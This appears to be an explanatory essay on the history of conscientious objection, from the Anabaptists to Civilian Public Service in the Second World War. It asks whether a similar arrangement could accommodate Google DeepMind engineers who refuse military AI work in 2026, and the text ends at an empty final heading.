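# Civilian Public Service and AI engineers who refuse military work: could alternative service accommodate them?

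## What conscientious objection is, and what AI engineers are refusing

A conscientious objector is a person who refuses military service, or a part of it, because conscience forbids it. Countries that conscript soldiers have treated objectors in ways ranging from prison to full exemption. During the Second World War the United States chose a policy between these extremes. Under Civilian Public Service (CPS), which ran from 1941 to 1947, nearly 12,000 objectors did unpaid civilian work in place of military service. The Mennonites, the Church of the Brethren and the Society of Friends (the Quakers) worked out the arrangement with the government and ran most of the camps. Historians call these three Christian bodies, which have a long tradition of refusing war, the historic peace churches.

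In recent years some engineers and researchers at commercial artificial intelligence (AI) companies have also refused military work, though no state has drafted them. Some have signed petitions and some have resigned. In 2026 a group at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is asking for permission to decline one kind of work and stay on to do another, which is closer to what the peace churches wanted in 1940. Could an arrangement like CPS accommodate them?

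### The basic terms

Selective Service, the US agency that registers and drafts men, controlled Civilian Public Service in the 1940s and still keeps rules ready for a future draft. Its *Conscientious Objectors* defines an objector as anyone opposed to serving in the armed forces "and/or bearing arms" on moral or religious principle. This includes both people who will serve in uniform but won't carry a weapon and people who won't join the armed forces at all.

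Objectors who are willing to wear the uniform can do noncombatant service, which means serving in the armed forces without weapons. President Roosevelt's 1940 definition began with "service in any unit which is unarmed at all times". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification of Conscientious Objectors* (1982) uses nearly the same words and adds any other assignment that does not involve bearing arms or training with them. According to The National WWII Museum's *Alternative Service*, roughly 25,000 objectors served this way in the Second World War, most of them as medics. Desmond Doss, the best known, became the first conscientious objector to receive the Medal of Honor.

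A man who refuses to join the military at all gets alternative service, which is civilian work in place of military service. Under current rules the term would be 24 months, the same as a conscript's. The Selective Service System's *National Alternative Service Program* lists suitable jobs in hospitals, schools, conservation, firefighting, farming and scientific research. Only public bodies and organisations that work for charity or the public welfare may employ these men, so a commercial AI laboratory would almost certainly not qualify.

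The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, derives a right to conscientious objection from freedom of thought, conscience and religion. According to a committee decision in the Atlas of Torture, an online database, a state may compel an objector to do civilian work instead of military service, but the work must be outside the military sphere and not under military command. It must also be "a real service to the community" and not punitive. CPS would have had trouble meeting the condition on command, because its two top officials, General Lewis Hershey and Colonel Louis Kosch, were army officers, according to The Civilian Public Service Story's *Work of National Importance*.

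Noncombatant service and alternative service are both forms of accommodation, a change in someone's duties that lets them avoid an act their conscience forbids. Accommodation also happens outside the military, as when a hospital excuses a nurse from assisting at abortions. Some objectors, called absolutists, refuse even alternative service because doing it would mean accepting conscription. In the 1940s, absolutists usually went to jail.

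### Five parts of an accommodation

Any accommodation, whoever grants it, excuses someone from a duty. It needs a test of who qualifies and a rule on which objections count. The person excused usually does a substitute task, and some organization has to run the arrangement and pay for it.

The test determines whether a man sincerely holds a belief, and the rule determines which sincere beliefs the state will honour. A man can be plainly sincere and still fail to qualify because the rule doesn't cover his belief, as happens to anyone who objects to one war but would fight in another.

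In CPS the five parts looked like this.

- The duty came from U.S. Congress' *Selective Training and Service Act of 1940* (1940), which made men between 21 and 36 liable for service in the land or naval forces.
- The test fell to local draft boards, which decided whether a man's objection came from "religious training and belief" and which took their instructions from Selective Service headquarters, as The Civilian Public Service Story's *Selective Service* explains.
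- The rule, in section 5(g) of the Act, admitted only men opposed to "participation in war in any form".
- The substitute was "work of national importance under civilian direction", and Roosevelt (1941), in *Executive Order 8675*, left the Director of Selective Service to decide what that meant.
- The running of it fell to the peace churches, which managed most of the camps and paid for them while Selective Service kept the final say.

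Several of these were compromises. The objectors' lobby wanted the Department of Justice to judge claims but got draft boards instead, according to The Civilian Public Service Story's *The Burke-Wadsworth Bill*. The churches agreed to fund the programme and to have the men work without wages, to show that objectors were willing to sacrifice something too, according to *Conscientious Objectors’ Second World War Protests* in the *British Journal for Military History*.

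At an AI company, most of the five elements of conscientious objection are missing. The duty comes from an employment contract, which the engineer signed and can end. No one has settled on a test or a rule. The natural substitute is another project in the same firm, and the natural payer is the employer. The employer would then be paying people to stay out of part of its own business, whereas the peace churches agreed with the men they fed.

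### What people object to

Civilian Public Service (CPS) was for people who objected to all war. Roodenko was one of them. In *Roodenko v. United States* (1944), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took it as given that he opposed war in any form. His draft classification, IV-E, sent men to civilian work.

A selective objector is a person who objects to a particular war and not to all war, such as a man who would have landed in Normandy but would not go to Vietnam. Current American draft regulations explicitly exclude selective objectors, however sincere, and Friends General Conference's *What is a Conscientious Objector?*, a Quaker guide, warns readers that federal law does not recognise their position. Among AI engineers, the closest parallel is the concern at DeepMind over Israel's use of the company's technology in Gaza. People who share that concern are not necessarily selective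 objectors, since someone can be appalled by that war without having worked out what they think about others.

A use-specific objector accepts some military work but refuses a particular use, such as autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, left Google DeepMind in 2026 after the company signed a deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that he had spent months pressing for stronger ones. Turner's own account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, is angry but, unlike the Mennonite objections of 1940, not pacifist. He argues that Google can work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from the Trump administration.

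A draft board would also have difficulty with an objection like his because today's regulations reject claims that rest solely on policy or pragmatism. A complaint about missing contract terms can sound like a policy objection, even when the issue deeply troubles the person making it.

### Who is doing the compelling

The same belief has different consequences depending on the objector's position. Roodenko was drafted, and Selective Service sent him to Camp No. 111 in Montezuma County, Colorado, where he had to stay regardless of his views on the work.

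An employee who refuses a task risks less than a conscript who refuses to serve. If a manager moves an engineer from forecasting electricity demand to working on software that picks targets for drones, the engineer can say no. The firm may then give her other work or dismiss her, but it can't prosecute her.

This situation is surprisingly hard to find among the best-known resignations. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes her own work as routing power more efficiently through the electrical grid. Nobody had asked her to build a weapon. She was troubled that the good projects made the company look better than it was. In an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its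 Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she called her work "building the nice face of the devil". She would have had few tasks to refuse even if she had the right to, and Turner likewise objected to a contract the company had signed. Tasks and contracts are harder to separate for engineers who work on a general-purpose model, an AI model trained once and then used for many tasks, civilian and military, because any improvement they make to it improves it for every customer.

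In the remaining situation, the engineer works for a firm under government orders. Her employer might want to excuse her but be unable to spare her, or the order might not allow it. No clear example has turned up so far. The nearest is the pressure on Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and refused the terms its competitors accepted for military use. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then ordered the armed forces and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic went to court over the label. This was a heavy penalty for refusing a customer's terms, but the government did not order the company to produce anything, so its engineers did not have to choose between their conscience and a legal order.

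### The demand at DeepMind

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Staff at DeepMind's London office, who are campaigning for union recognition, want each employee to have a moral refusal right, meaning a right to decline a project on moral grounds without being punished. They also want an independent ethics body and the return of an earlier pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) describes the right loosely, as moral refusal for "certain projects", with no test and no substitute task. The organisers who spoke to Steinhorn for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) were more specific. They are thinking above all of technology that would let armed forces automate killing, so theirs is largely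 a use-specific objection. They say the company's legal position is that a union may bargain over hours and holiday pay, but not over which contracts or technologies its members work on.

### Leaving

The government prosecuted Roodenko for refusing to do his assigned work at the Colorado camp, and the Tenth Circuit upheld his conviction. In the same year another federal court held in *United States ex rel. Zucker v. Osborne* that Congress has full power to conscript people for civilian work in wartime. Men in CPS could not quit, and after Pearl Harbor they had to serve "for the duration" of the war. Liguori, by contrast, wrote her colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human" and left her job.

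An employer can argue that this difference matters a great deal. The Human Rights Committee describes a right to exemption from *compulsory* military service, and a job at Google is not compulsory. On this view, the engineer already has the best possible accommodation, because she can work for someone else without having a board examine her beliefs or spending two years working in a hospital laundry.

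The engineers can reply that leaving is a poor remedy. They lose a job they may have wanted for years, and the work they objected to continues without them. Leaving didn't free Liguori to speak, because her contract barred her for life from sharing negative opinions about DeepMind, a clause the company now says it will change. The engineers can also point out that being able to leave gives them bargaining power that drafted men never had. The organisers told Steinhorn that DeepMind's researchers are scarce and hard to replace, and a company that fears losing them has a reason to bargain.

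The freedom to resign therefore weakens the engineer's claim to accommodation as a right, but strengthens her bargaining position when she asks for it as a term of employment. That freedom has limits, since a researcher whose visa depends on her job can't leave as easily as a colleague who is a citizen. But she can usually leave, and Roodenko could not. CPS does little to support her case if he was excused because the state was compelling him to serve, but it still offers some support if he was excused because nobody should have to take part in what they believe is killing.

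## How refusing to bear arms led to alternative service, 1527 to 1940

The Mennonites who negotiated with the US government in 1940 accepted that governments fight wars, but they held that a Christian could not fight in them. They inherited this view from the Anabaptists, radicals of the Reformation who baptised adults instead of infants and wanted a church of believers only. In February 1527 a group of Anabaptists met at Schleitheim, near the present Swiss-German border, and agreed on seven articles. Historians attribute the text to Michael Sattler, a former Benedictine monk whom the authorities executed shortly afterwards.

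### The Anabaptist argument

The sixth article, in the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *An Anabaptist Confession of Faith*, begins by calling the sword "ordained of God outside the perfection of Christ". By the sword, Sattler meant the force magistrates use to punish the wicked and protect the good, and he thought God wanted them to have it. Inside the "perfection of Christ", meaning the church, the only penalty is the ban, in which the congregation warns a sinner and excludes him if the warning fails.

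Sattler then answers some objections. He says a Christian may not use the sword even to defend good people or out of love, because when the law condemned a woman to stoning, Jesus told her to sin no more. A Christian also may not be a magistrate, even if people choose him, because Christ fled when people wanted to make him king. The fourth article also requires believers to give up weapons and armour, whether they would use them for friends or against enemies, because Christ said not to resist evil. The seventh forbids oaths, and refusing to swear them caused nearly as much trouble with rulers as refusing to fight.

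This is the root of nonresistance, the teaching that a Christian may not use force, even in defence or for the state. The argument applies whether or not a war is just and whatever weapon a soldier carries. Sattler did not ask rulers to disarm. Von Schlachta (2025), in *Mennonites and Military Service*, concludes that on these premises living nonviolently required withdrawing from society. *Unlearning Obedience* (2023) goes further and reads the article on the sword mainly as a rule about how the church governs itself, and only secondarily as ethics.

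Anabaptists never agreed completely. By 1693 a Dutch Mennonite preacher, Engel Arentson van Dooregeest, was attacking war itself, arguing that nobody can punish the guilty in a war without hurting innocent people more than the guilty. Von Schlachta quotes him calling even a just war "street robbery".

### The Quaker peace testimony

Dooregeest's argument is closer to that of the Quakers, who began in England around 1650 and never divided the world as Sattler did. In a declaration to Charles II in January 1661, George Fox and other leading Quakers renounced "all outward wars and strife" for any purpose. They wrote that the spirit of Christ, which guided them, would never move them to fight. Quakers also believed that this spirit speaks in everyone, so they thought war was wrong for kings too, and that a king might come to see this. They therefore took part in politics, and they dominated the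 government of Pennsylvania for about seventy years, although Schleitheim would have barred them from holding office. Several resigned from the Pennsylvania assembly in 1756 after the colony declared war on the Delaware.

The two traditions therefore made different demands of a state that drafted them. Mennonites did not object to conscription itself. Peace Theology's *Civilian Public Service and Mennonite Pacifism* quotes Elmer Ediger, a Mennonite in CPS, who thought a Christian should obey the government "except when I am asked to sin". If the state compelled him to go one mile, he would voluntarily go a second. Many objectors from other backgrounds denied that the government had any right to conscript people, and some hoped to convert the country to pacifism. Gordon Zahn, a sociologist and himself an objector, compared the forms draftees filled in to support their claims. He found that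 Quakers wrote personal arguments against war, while Mennonites often only cited Bible verses, in answers so alike that they seemed to come from a shared template.

An engineer who writes an open letter asking her company to give up weapons contracts is acting more like a Quaker than a Mennonite, because she wants to change what the company does. Excusing her from the work would address only part of her complaint. Mennonites mostly wanted to be excused, which made them easier for states to bargain with.

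### Paying for exemption in the Netherlands and Prussia

For about three centuries, governments that excused people from bearing arms usually required a payment instead. In 1575 William of Orange, who led the Dutch revolt against Spain, let Mennonites pay in place of serving. Two years later the magistrates of Middelburg closed the shops of Mennonites who would not swear the civic oath. The shopkeepers petitioned William, and an order published by the Huygens Institute preserves the substance of their appeal. They wrote that they had paid every tax for years, and that their taxes had helped win freedom of conscience, the cause for which the war with Spain was fought. They also warned that driving Mennonites out would damage trade throughout the region. William told the town to accept a plain "yes" in place of the oath and let the shops reopen.

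The state gained revenue and commerce from this arrangement. The Mennonites had to accept a lower civic status because people who refused to swear oaths could not hold public office, although Hamm (2012), in *Mennonites, Natural Knowledge, and the Dutch Golden Age*, thinks few of them minded. The petitioners were also in the awkward position of claiming credit for a war effort that they had helped pay for but would not join. On a smaller scale, 153 Mennonite households paid a tax that excused them from the night watch, according to a list of taxpayers described in Anabaptist Historians' *Considering Seventeenth-Century Schutzgeld* (2020).

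Danzig, now Gdańsk, made its Mennonites pay in wartime for soldiers to take their place. According to Klassen's *When Caesar Looks Like God*, they also fought fires during the bombardment of the 1730s and kept the besiegers from setting the city ablaze. Most of the Mennonites in the surrounding Vistula delta came under Prussian rule in 1772. Frederick the Great charged this community of about 13,000 a total of 5,000 thalers a year, which went to a military academy at Culm, and in 1780 he gave them a charter exempting them from military service "for ever".

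Frederick was also losing recruits, because in Prussia the duty to supply soldiers went with the land, and farms that Mennonites bought no longer supplied any. In 1789 his successor forbade Mennonites to acquire more land without special permission, which left families with several sons little hope of settling more than one on a farm. That same year the first large group of Mennonite emigrants from Prussia settled in the south of the Russian empire.

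Some Mennonites wondered whether they could rightly pay another man to fight and perhaps die for them. Christian Unzicker, a Hessian Mennonite, argued in 1867 that they could, because the substitute would have enlisted anyway and now had some money to save. The argument is awkward because, if someone else will do the killing regardless, refusing changes only who does it. It works only if the point of refusing is to avoid killing people oneself. The same is true for anyone who moves to another team at an AI company while a colleague takes over the weapons project.

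The exemption lasted until 1867. Liberals had come to think that equal citizens should have equal duties, and some Mennonites agreed. Hermann von Beckerath, a member of the Mennonite church in Krefeld, had told the Frankfurt parliament of 1848 that a free state could not give anyone such a privilege. The delta congregations replied that they were obeying Christ, whose commandments no ruler could change, and that their refusal did not depend on whether a government's intentions were good or evil.

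In 1867, deputies in the North German parliament voted down the Mennonites' exemption from military service but kept one for the princely families (Jantzen, *Whoever Will Not Defend His Homeland Should Leave It!*, 2003). King William I then offered a compromise, reproduced in full in Anabaptist Historians' *Mennonites Accept and Contest Military Service in the German East* (2018). From March 1868, Mennonites could serve as medics, clerks, artisans or teamsters, though teamsters still had to carry weapons in case someone attacked their wagons.

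The compromise split the community. In 1869 more than 1,800 Mennonites petitioned for their old exemption and offered to give up the vote in return, while almost 1,300 signed another petition demanding full civil rights. About fifteen per cent eventually emigrated. Johann Dyck, who missed the deadline for leaving, refused the uniform in 1872, so soldiers put it on him by force. He also refused the oath, and the army repeatedly confined him for up to seven days at a time.

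The order of 1868 also moved the decision from the congregation to each young man, who now had a right he could use or ignore. An 1874 law stopped elders from excommunicating members for obeying the state. The moral refusal right that DeepMind staff want would also belong to individuals, and a union, like the elders, could not make its members use it.

### The Russian forestry service

The Mennonites who moved to Russia had a promise of exemption there too, but they lost it when the empire introduced universal conscription in 1874. Thousands began to leave for North America. This alarmed officials, who valued them as farmers, and the governor-general of the southern provinces advised the government to find a pretext for exempting them. According to *Forest Teams as an Alternative Service of the Mennonites* (Erokhina, 2019), which draws on Russian state archives, the tsar sent a general to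 more than sixty colonies in 1874 to persuade people to stay. A law of 1875 excused Mennonites from bearing arms and let them serve in naval workshops, fire brigades or forestry units instead. The law did not cover anyone who joined the church or arrived in Russia after the start of 1874.

The Mennonites chose forestry work over the medical corps because the medical corps is part of the war effort in wartime, according to *Forsteidienst* (1956) in the Global Anabaptist Mennonite Encyclopedia (GAMEO). They asked for fixed camps near their settlements and under a civilian department, so that ministers could look after the men and outsiders would not influence them. After long negotiations the government agreed in 1880, and the first recruits went out the following spring.

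The churches paid for the barracks, food and clothing. The state supplied tools and paid 20 kopeks for each working day, but sent the money to the Mennonites' elected representative rather than to the men. Mennonite commissions raised the rest through levies on the colonies. Neufeldt-Fast (2023), in *Non-Resistant Service*, puts the yearly cost at between 60,000 and 70,000 roubles in the early 1880s and about 350,000 by 1914, when some 1,200 men were serving, or roughly 290 roubles a man. A handsome new school cost 12,000 roubles at the time. Estate owners paid four kopeks for each desiatina of land (a little over a hectare), while other farmers paid thirteen, and the estate owners resisted when the others tried to change this.

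The state got new forests on the southern steppe for its 20 kopeks a day and, under an 1884 agreement, ownership of the barracks after twenty years. In one year, 79 men at a single camp planted 1.2 million saplings. Erokhina concludes that, above all, the arrangement slowed the emigration considerably. The churches kept their young men together and out of the army, but they gave up each man for as long as four years and accepted supervision by foresters with officers' ranks. A man who broke the rules could spend days in a cell on bread and salt, with hot food only every third day.

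Mennonites disagreed about whether the tree-planting service was worth having. A minister visiting from North America in 1892 thought the men were growing in discipline and faith. The elders at home complained more often about dance music than about drinking. Jacob Janzen, who grew up in the camps as a chaplain's son and later served in them, wrote that the workers "could not find any purpose in the work they did". He thought the privilege had a "deteriorating effect" on the young. Planting trees satisfied the state and left consciences clear, but it had no obvious connection to peace.

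The Mennonites dropped their objection to medical work in the First World War. Two days after Russia went to war with Germany in 1914, their leaders offered to form complete medical units to bring the wounded back from the front, according to *Mennonite Medical Orderlies in World War I* (2023). They knew they had to prove their patriotism to keep their land. About 14,000 Mennonites served during the war, roughly half of them in forestry.

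This was the nearest precedent for CPS, which also put men to work in forests while their churches fed them. The Russian churches got a civilian department put in charge, which the American churches failed to do in 1940.

### The American law of 1864

The first federal draft of the American Civil War made no special provision for objectors. Many pacifists didn't need one, because any drafted man could pay $300 or hire a substitute. The Seventh-day Adventists did not seek recognition as noncombatants while anyone could pay the fee, according to *Basic Provisions for Noncombatants*, a history of that church from EGW Writings. Some states also exempted religious pacifists, and the federal government did not draft men who held these exemptions, according to a text from Oxford University Press.

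In February 1864, Congress added a federal rule in *An Act to amend an Act*. It classed members of denominations whose articles of faith forbade bearing arms as noncombatants if they could show that they had lived consistently with their professed belief. The Secretary of War would assign them to hospitals or to the care of freed slaves, or they could pay $300 towards the care of sick and wounded soldiers.

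The government gained hospital workers or money from men who would have been useless as soldiers. The churches accepted the War Department's authority over their members and a rule that did not cover men whose objection was personal rather than their church's. Mennonites, who had long paid for exemption, generally found the fee tolerable, but many Quakers saw it as a fine for obeying God. Cyrus Pringle, a Vermont Quaker drafted in 1863, refused to let his uncle pay for him, reasoning as the absolutists of the 1940s later would. Soldiers tied him to the ground for hours to make him carry a rifle, and he went home only after Lincoln intervened.

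### The First World War

In 1917, Congress took away the option of paying to avoid service. That year's draft law let members of "well-recognized" religious bodies that opposed war avoid combat, but they still had to do whatever service the President declared noncombatant. President Wilson did not define noncombatant service until March 1918, ten months after the law passed.

By then the army had been drafting objectors for months. Peace Theology explains that the churches realised too late how the system worked. A draft board could certify a man as an objector, but he went to a military camp regardless, and only there, already under military law, could he refuse to serve. Officers and other recruits had every chance to change his mind first. The War Department counted 20,873 certified objectors who entered the army, of whom 3,989 still held to their refusal in the camps. The others, about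 four in five, accepted military duties of some kind. The department reported in 1919 what became of those who held out:

| Outcome | Men |
|---|---|
| Accepted noncombatant service after first refusing | 1,300 |
| Went to work on farms, on furlough from the army | 1,200 |
| Went to France with a Quaker relief unit | 99 |
| Went to prison after a court-martial | 450 |
| Were still in camp, their cases unsettled, when the war ended | 940 |

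In March 1918 Congress let the army release soldiers for farm work because farmers were short of labour, and the War Department also used the law to get rid of some objectors by furloughing them to farms. These men earned no more than a private's pay, and anything the farmer owed above that went to the Red Cross. Many objectors had spent months in camp before this civilian work became available.

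The courts-martial handed down 17 death sentences, none of which the army carried out, and 142 life terms. The last prisoners were released in 1920.

In 1918, three brothers named Hofer and Jacob Wipf refused to put on the army uniform, and a court-martial sentenced each of them to twenty years. All four were Hutterites, Anabaptists who own their property in common. At Alcatraz, then a military prison, guards kept them in cells below ground and chained them upright by the wrists. The army moved them to Fort Leavenworth in Kansas that November, where Joseph and Michael Hofer died within days of each other, after the war had ended. The official cause was pneumonia, and influenza was also killing healthy soldiers that autumn. Hutterites have always regarded the brothers as martyrs, and Peace Theology attributes their deaths to how the army treated them.

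### From Newton to the Burke-Wadsworth bill

The peace churches spent the 1920s and 1930s trying to prevent this from happening to their sons again. In October 1935, eighty leaders of the Mennonites, Brethren and Friends met in Newton, Kansas, where many Mennonites from Prussia and Russia had settled in the 1870s. According to The Civilian Public Service Story, they pledged to coordinate their preparations for war. The label "historic peace churches" became common after this meeting. It suited the Mennonites, many of whom disliked being called pacifists because they associated the word with politics.

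In January 1940, a joint delegation took Roosevelt a plan under which civilians would judge objectors' claims and civilian agencies would supervise their work, so that a sincere objector would never come under army control. That June, the first version of the draft bill named after Senator Edward Burke and Representative James Wadsworth included neither provision. Its sponsors had more or less copied the 1917 rule, which allowed noncombatant service for members of recognised pacifist sects and offered nothing to anyone else.

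The churches sent people to testify and lobby through the summer, the Quakers most energetically, and won two large changes. An objector no longer had to belong to a peace church, as long as his objection came from religious training and belief. A man who rejected noncombatant service could do civilian work instead. Objectors could also make their claims before induction, which might have kept the Hofers out of prison.

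Congress refused many of the churches' other requests. The Quakers had asked it to exempt absolutists, who would accept neither the army nor alternative service. British tribunals could grant complete exemption, but the American law did not allow it. The law also excluded objectors whose reasons were not religious. The churches did not want draft boards to judge claims, but Congress gave them that job. The churches also wanted a civilian department to run the work, as the Russian Mennonites had. Peace Theology observes that control went to Selective Service, whose first priority was finding soldiers.

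The last question to settle was who would pay for the camps. Late in 1940 the churches proposed that the government run and pay for some of them. Roosevelt refused, so the churches had to either pay for everything themselves or go back to Congress for money. They did not trust Congress to leave the law unchanged, so they agreed to pay.

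## How Civilian Public Service worked and where it failed

The churches agreed to pay for the camps, which made them responsible for managing men whom the government had drafted and classified. The rules came from one subsection of the draft law and an executive order of four short paragraphs.

### Section 5(g)

Subsection 5(g) exempted a man from combatant training and service if his opposition to war in any form came from "religious training and belief". Courts disagreed about how much the word "religious" covered. A man who qualified served in the army as a noncombatant or, if his conscience forbade that too, did civilian work "in lieu of such induction".

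U.S. Congress' *Selective Training and Service Act* (1940) gives military pay, disability compensation and the right to return to one's old job to men "inducted" into the land or naval forces. The army never inducted the men in CPS, so the Act promised them none of these.

Other sections of the law also affected objectors. Section 7 banned hiring a substitute or buying an exemption, as Mennonites had done for centuries. Section 5(d) exempted ministers altogether, and Jehovah's Witnesses tried to use it because they regarded themselves as ministers. Section 5(e) let the President defer men whose work was necessary to the national health, safety or interest. Officials had to decide each case individually, so a laboratory could not claim deferment for its whole staff.

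### From registration to release

To enter Civilian Public Service, a man first registered with his local draft board. One member of the Brethren in Christ, a nonresistant church, registered when he turned eighteen in April 1944, after Congress had lowered the draft age. He recalls in *A Civilian Public Service Story* that he asked for objector status because of his church's position and his own beliefs. The board granted it the next month, and he then had a physical examination.

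A draft board could classify an objector as I-A-O, for noncombatant service, or IV-E, for civilian work. According to The Civilian Public Service Story, some boards approved most claims and others refused most of them. Local business leaders and veterans often sat on the boards, and few of them sympathised with pacifists. The boards also had some hard cases to decide. A truck driver named Cox registered in October 1940, and his board found him physically unfit. In March 1942 it changed his classification to I-A, which made him available to fight. Ten days later he asked for IV-E, explaining that he had become a Jehovah's Witness that January. The U.S. Supreme Court, which later heard his case, noted that the board at first rejected the claim. The timing gave the board an obvious reason to doubt him.

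A man who lost could appeal. The appeal board had to send his case to the Department of Justice, which investigated, held a hearing on the "character and good faith" of his objections and recommended a decision. The board had to consider the recommendation but did not have to follow it, so this was a weak version of what the objectors' lobby had asked for.

The courts offered little further help. In *Falbo v. United States* (1944), a man who had disobeyed an order to report for civilian work argued that his board should have classed him as a minister. The Supreme Court ruled that a mistaken classification was no defence, and that Congress did not have to let anyone challenge his classification in court until the service had finally accepted him.

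Once a man had a IV-E classification, the Director of Selective Service assigned him to a camp, and he needed permission to go anywhere else. After Pearl Harbor, nobody had a release date. Releasing everyone took more than a year and a half after the war, and the programme closed in April 1947.

### How many men

According to The Civilian Public Service Story, 72,354 of the 34,506,923 men who registered claimed to be conscientious objectors, or about one in 480.

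| What happened to the claimants | Men |
|---|---|
| Failed the physical examination | about 27,000 |
| Accepted noncombatant service | about 25,000 |
| Entered CPS | just under 12,000 |
| Went to prison | 6,086 |
| Not accounted for | about 2,300 |

The last row is calculated by subtraction, and nobody seems to have explained the gap. Rounding may account for some of it. The rest may be men who lost their claims and then served as ordinary soldiers, although that number looks low if many boards were as hostile as the objectors remembered. Some men appear in two rows because the government paroled prisoners into CPS, and correcting for that would make the gap larger.

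The National WWII Museum gives a lower count of 43,000 objectors, which leaves out the men who failed the physical and the unexplained cases. Friends Journal's *Recollections of a World War II Conscientious Objector* divides the prisoners into 4,400 Jehovah's Witnesses and 1,700 absolutists, who refused to cooperate with conscription. The distinction matters because most Witnesses went to prison over the ministers' exemption.

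The men in CPS belonged to more than 220 denominations and on average had more schooling than the men in the army. *The People*, a profile of them, lists physicians, physicists, lawyers and artists alongside the farmers. Mennonites were the largest group, with 4,665. The Quakers had lobbied hardest for the law but supplied only 951. Peace Theology estimates that about half of drafted Mennonites chose CPS, while fewer than one in ten drafted Quakers and Brethren did. Many young men from the churches that had negotiated the arrangement therefore went into uniform.

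### Who was in charge

Selective Service oversaw the program. Under it, the National Service Board for Religious Objectors passed messages between Washington and the churches. Church representatives held most of the board's seats. Each church ran camps through its own agency: the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the Brethren Service Committee or the Mennonite Central Committee. During the working day, the men in the camps usually took instructions from another body, such as the Forest Service.

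Roosevelt's order gave the Director of Selective Service "general supervision and control" of the work and allowed him to accept the voluntary services of private organisations, which was the only basis for the churches' role. The churches had imagined a partnership, but Colonel Kosch, who ran the camp programme, told them that objectors were draftees just as soldiers were. "The Peace Churches are only camp managers," he said. By late 1944, according to the Tenth Circuit, religious bodies managed 105 of the 108 projects then operating, and all of them followed the same government rules.

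Several prosecuted men argued that this was military direction and therefore illegal. In *Kramer v. United States* (1945), the Sixth Circuit answered that civilians supervised the actual work and that the War Department had detached General Hershey from army duty, so he ran Selective Service as a civil officer. It also noted that the army could not court-martial anyone in CPS. That last point is strong, since in 1918 a court-martial had sent the Hofer brothers to Alcatraz. The rest is less convincing, because the men were complaining about who wrote the rules, and having civilian camp superintendents did not change that.

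### The work

The first camp opened near Baltimore on 15 May 1941, under Quaker management. Like many of the early sites, it used barracks left by the Civilian Conservation Corps, a New Deal programme of outdoor jobs for unemployed young men, and the objectors did much the same work. In all, they worked more than eight million days at about 150 camps and units. Preventing and fighting forest fires took up nearly a quarter of that time. Soil conservation took up a sixth, and the men dug 1,200 miles of ditches and built 164 reservoirs. Most of it was slow work with hand tools in remote places, but by the end of the war 240 men had served as smokejumpers, parachuting into roadless country to put out fires.

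Many of the men wanted to work with people instead. Selective Service feared that the public would object, but mental hospitals were losing attendants to better-paid war jobs. The first hospital units opened in June 1942. About 3,000 CPS men eventually worked in 41 mental hospitals in 20 states, usually for 72 hours a week or more. In some wards one attendant looked after a hundred patients.

The men were appalled by how the hospitals treated patients, and some smuggled in cameras. *Life* magazine published some of the pictures in May 1946, causing a national uproar. Four men from the Quaker unit at Byberry, the state hospital in Philadelphia, had meanwhile set up a programme to improve conditions everywhere. They published a journal for attendants and compiled a survey of the hospitals, *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, and their programme grew into the National Mental Health Foundation. The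 Mennonites set up a mental health agency in 1947 and later opened three small hospitals, then more. These results are the best evidence that alternative service could do lasting good, although they came from work that Selective Service had been reluctant to allow.

Some assignments did use a man's training. Angell's *Training Schools* (1944) described 244 CPS men at fourteen state institutions, most of them for people with intellectual disabilities. At Cheltenham, a Maryland school for delinquent Black boys, a CPS psychologist did all the psychological testing, and two CPS social workers handled four-fifths of the casework.

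Other men volunteered as subjects for medical research. Scientists studied hepatitis in them at Yale, malaria at six universities and a cheap way of controlling typhus at Harvard. The best-known experiment took place at the University of Minnesota, where researchers wanted to learn how to feed starving civilians as the Allies advanced through Europe. They chose 36 men from 200 volunteers and began in November 1944. The study ran in four stages:

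- For three months the men ate 3,200 calories a day, to set a baseline.
- For six months they ate about 1,570 calories a day, mostly potatoes, root vegetables, bread and noodles. They also had to exercise, help in the laboratory and attend classes.
- For three months the researchers fed them between 2,000 and 3,000 calories a day.
- For the last two months they could eat as much as they liked.

The men lost a quarter of their body weight, and their favourite pastime was reading cookbooks. The researchers dropped four who no longer met the criteria. Germany surrendered before the study ended, so the results came too late for the people it was meant to help first, but the final report is still a standard work on starvation.

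Nobody ordered these men to take part, and their consent was real, but they gave it under pressure that an ordinary volunteer would not have felt. Neighbours called them cowards, and The National WWII Museum reports that the abuse drove many of them to volunteer for dangerous work in the hope of changing people's minds.

### What it cost and who paid

The government paid for transport and technical supervision. The men, their families and their churches covered most of the living costs, which came to nearly $2 million a year, or around $250 a man. That figure comes from a document by religious groups that Eleanor Roosevelt quoted in her newspaper column in June 1944. The Mennonite Central Committee alone received more than $3 million in donations over the life of the programme, as well as food. AFSC gives the men's monthly allowance as $2.50, while the government's own camps paid $5.

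An army private earned $50 a month from June 1942. At that rate, eight million days of labour would have cost about $13 million, or about $15 million if a month counts as 26 working days. The museum's figures for the Mennonite camps, 2.2 million days worth an estimated $4 million, work out to about $1.80 a day, which is consistent with army pay. The religious groups claimed over $25 million for the first three years alone, presumably because they valued the work at closer to civilian wages. The estimate based on army pay leaves out what a private received on top of his pay, including free food and support for his wife and children.

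Many CPS men missed financial support most. The National Park Service's *Patapsco Camp (WWII Civilian Public Service Site)* notes that some later left CPS for noncombatant service to support themselves. Churches had offered unpaid work as proof of sincerity, but in practice a man's ability to stay depended on his savings as much as his conviction. A single Mennonite whose congregation sent canned fruit could stay for years, while a Methodist with two children and no pacifist church to help him could not.

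### Keeping objectors out of sight

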